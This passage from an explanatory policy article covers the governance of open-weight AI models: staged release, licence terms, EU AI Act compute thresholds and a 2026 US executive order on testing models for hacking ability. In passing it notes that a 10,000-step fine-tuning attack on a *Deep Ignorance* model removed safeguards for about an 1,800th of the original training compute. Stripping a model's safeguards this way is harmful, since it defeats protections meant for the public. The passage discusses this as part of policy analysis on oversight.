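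Thresholds and staged access are easy to combine. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of openness in which a developer publishes weights only with credible evidence that it can manage the risks. They note that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A proposal published in Just Security would enforce a common standard by making access to the US market depend on passing tests. That could influence companies that want American customers, but it wouldn't stop other developers from posting weights online.

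Thinking Machines suggests releasing models in stages. A developer might offer a model through a monitored service, let customers fine-tune it there, and give vetted defenders early access. The developer would publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so. The company says the stages have to move quickly, because defenders learn little of use from an outdated model.

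Staged access lets the developer use safeguards that work well on hosted models while it decides whether to release the weights. Kimi K3 had a short stage of this kind. The release of its weights was planned for 11 days after its announcement, and the British and American evaluation appeared during that time. Moonshot could still have delayed the release if the testers had found something alarming. But staged access is useful only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights, and if it has already promised a release date, bad results may come too late to change its plans.

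Licence terms have done less to control open models. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes despite a ban in the licence. Legal liability has more effect on companies with money and a reputation to lose. Gomes writes that under the EU's revised product liability rules, a company that deploys a modified model can be liable for the harm the model causes. This gives the company a reason to restore missing safeguards, but doesn't deter someone who runs the model anonymously.

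Stronger public defences would help whether a model is open, closed or stolen. The US order that created the testing framework also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order calls for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities wider access to security tools, including advanced AI where appropriate. Such repairs can reduce the danger from an open model years after its release.

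### European rules

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban developers from publishing weights. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, though its developer can contest this. Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, to run tests that include adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

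A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

The law has less to offer when somebody modifies a small model. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, this gives

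$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22},$$

far below the threshold for systemic risk. The 10,000-step attack on that model used 305 million tokens, or about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That is roughly an 1,800th of the original training. The European Commission's guidelines make someone who modifies a model responsible for it as a provider only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that the changes that remove safeguards are usually much too small to count. Other laws may still apply to what the person does with the model.

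### The American testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order states that the section containing these measures doesn't authorise mandatory licensing for developing or publishing AI models.

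The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. The distinction comes from the framework the agencies wrote to carry out the order, which the White House has kept private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either condition. The framework also reportedly specifies that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

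Some lawyers and policy experts doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice for closed models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. The framework leaves out open models, where review could make the most difference because nobody can withdraw the weights if testers find a problem later.

Leaving open models out of the framework doesn't necessarily help their developers. Fortune (2026) reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models. The order's test covers only hacking, so an extension on the same terms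 would still leave out biology, where the case for withholding weights is stronger.
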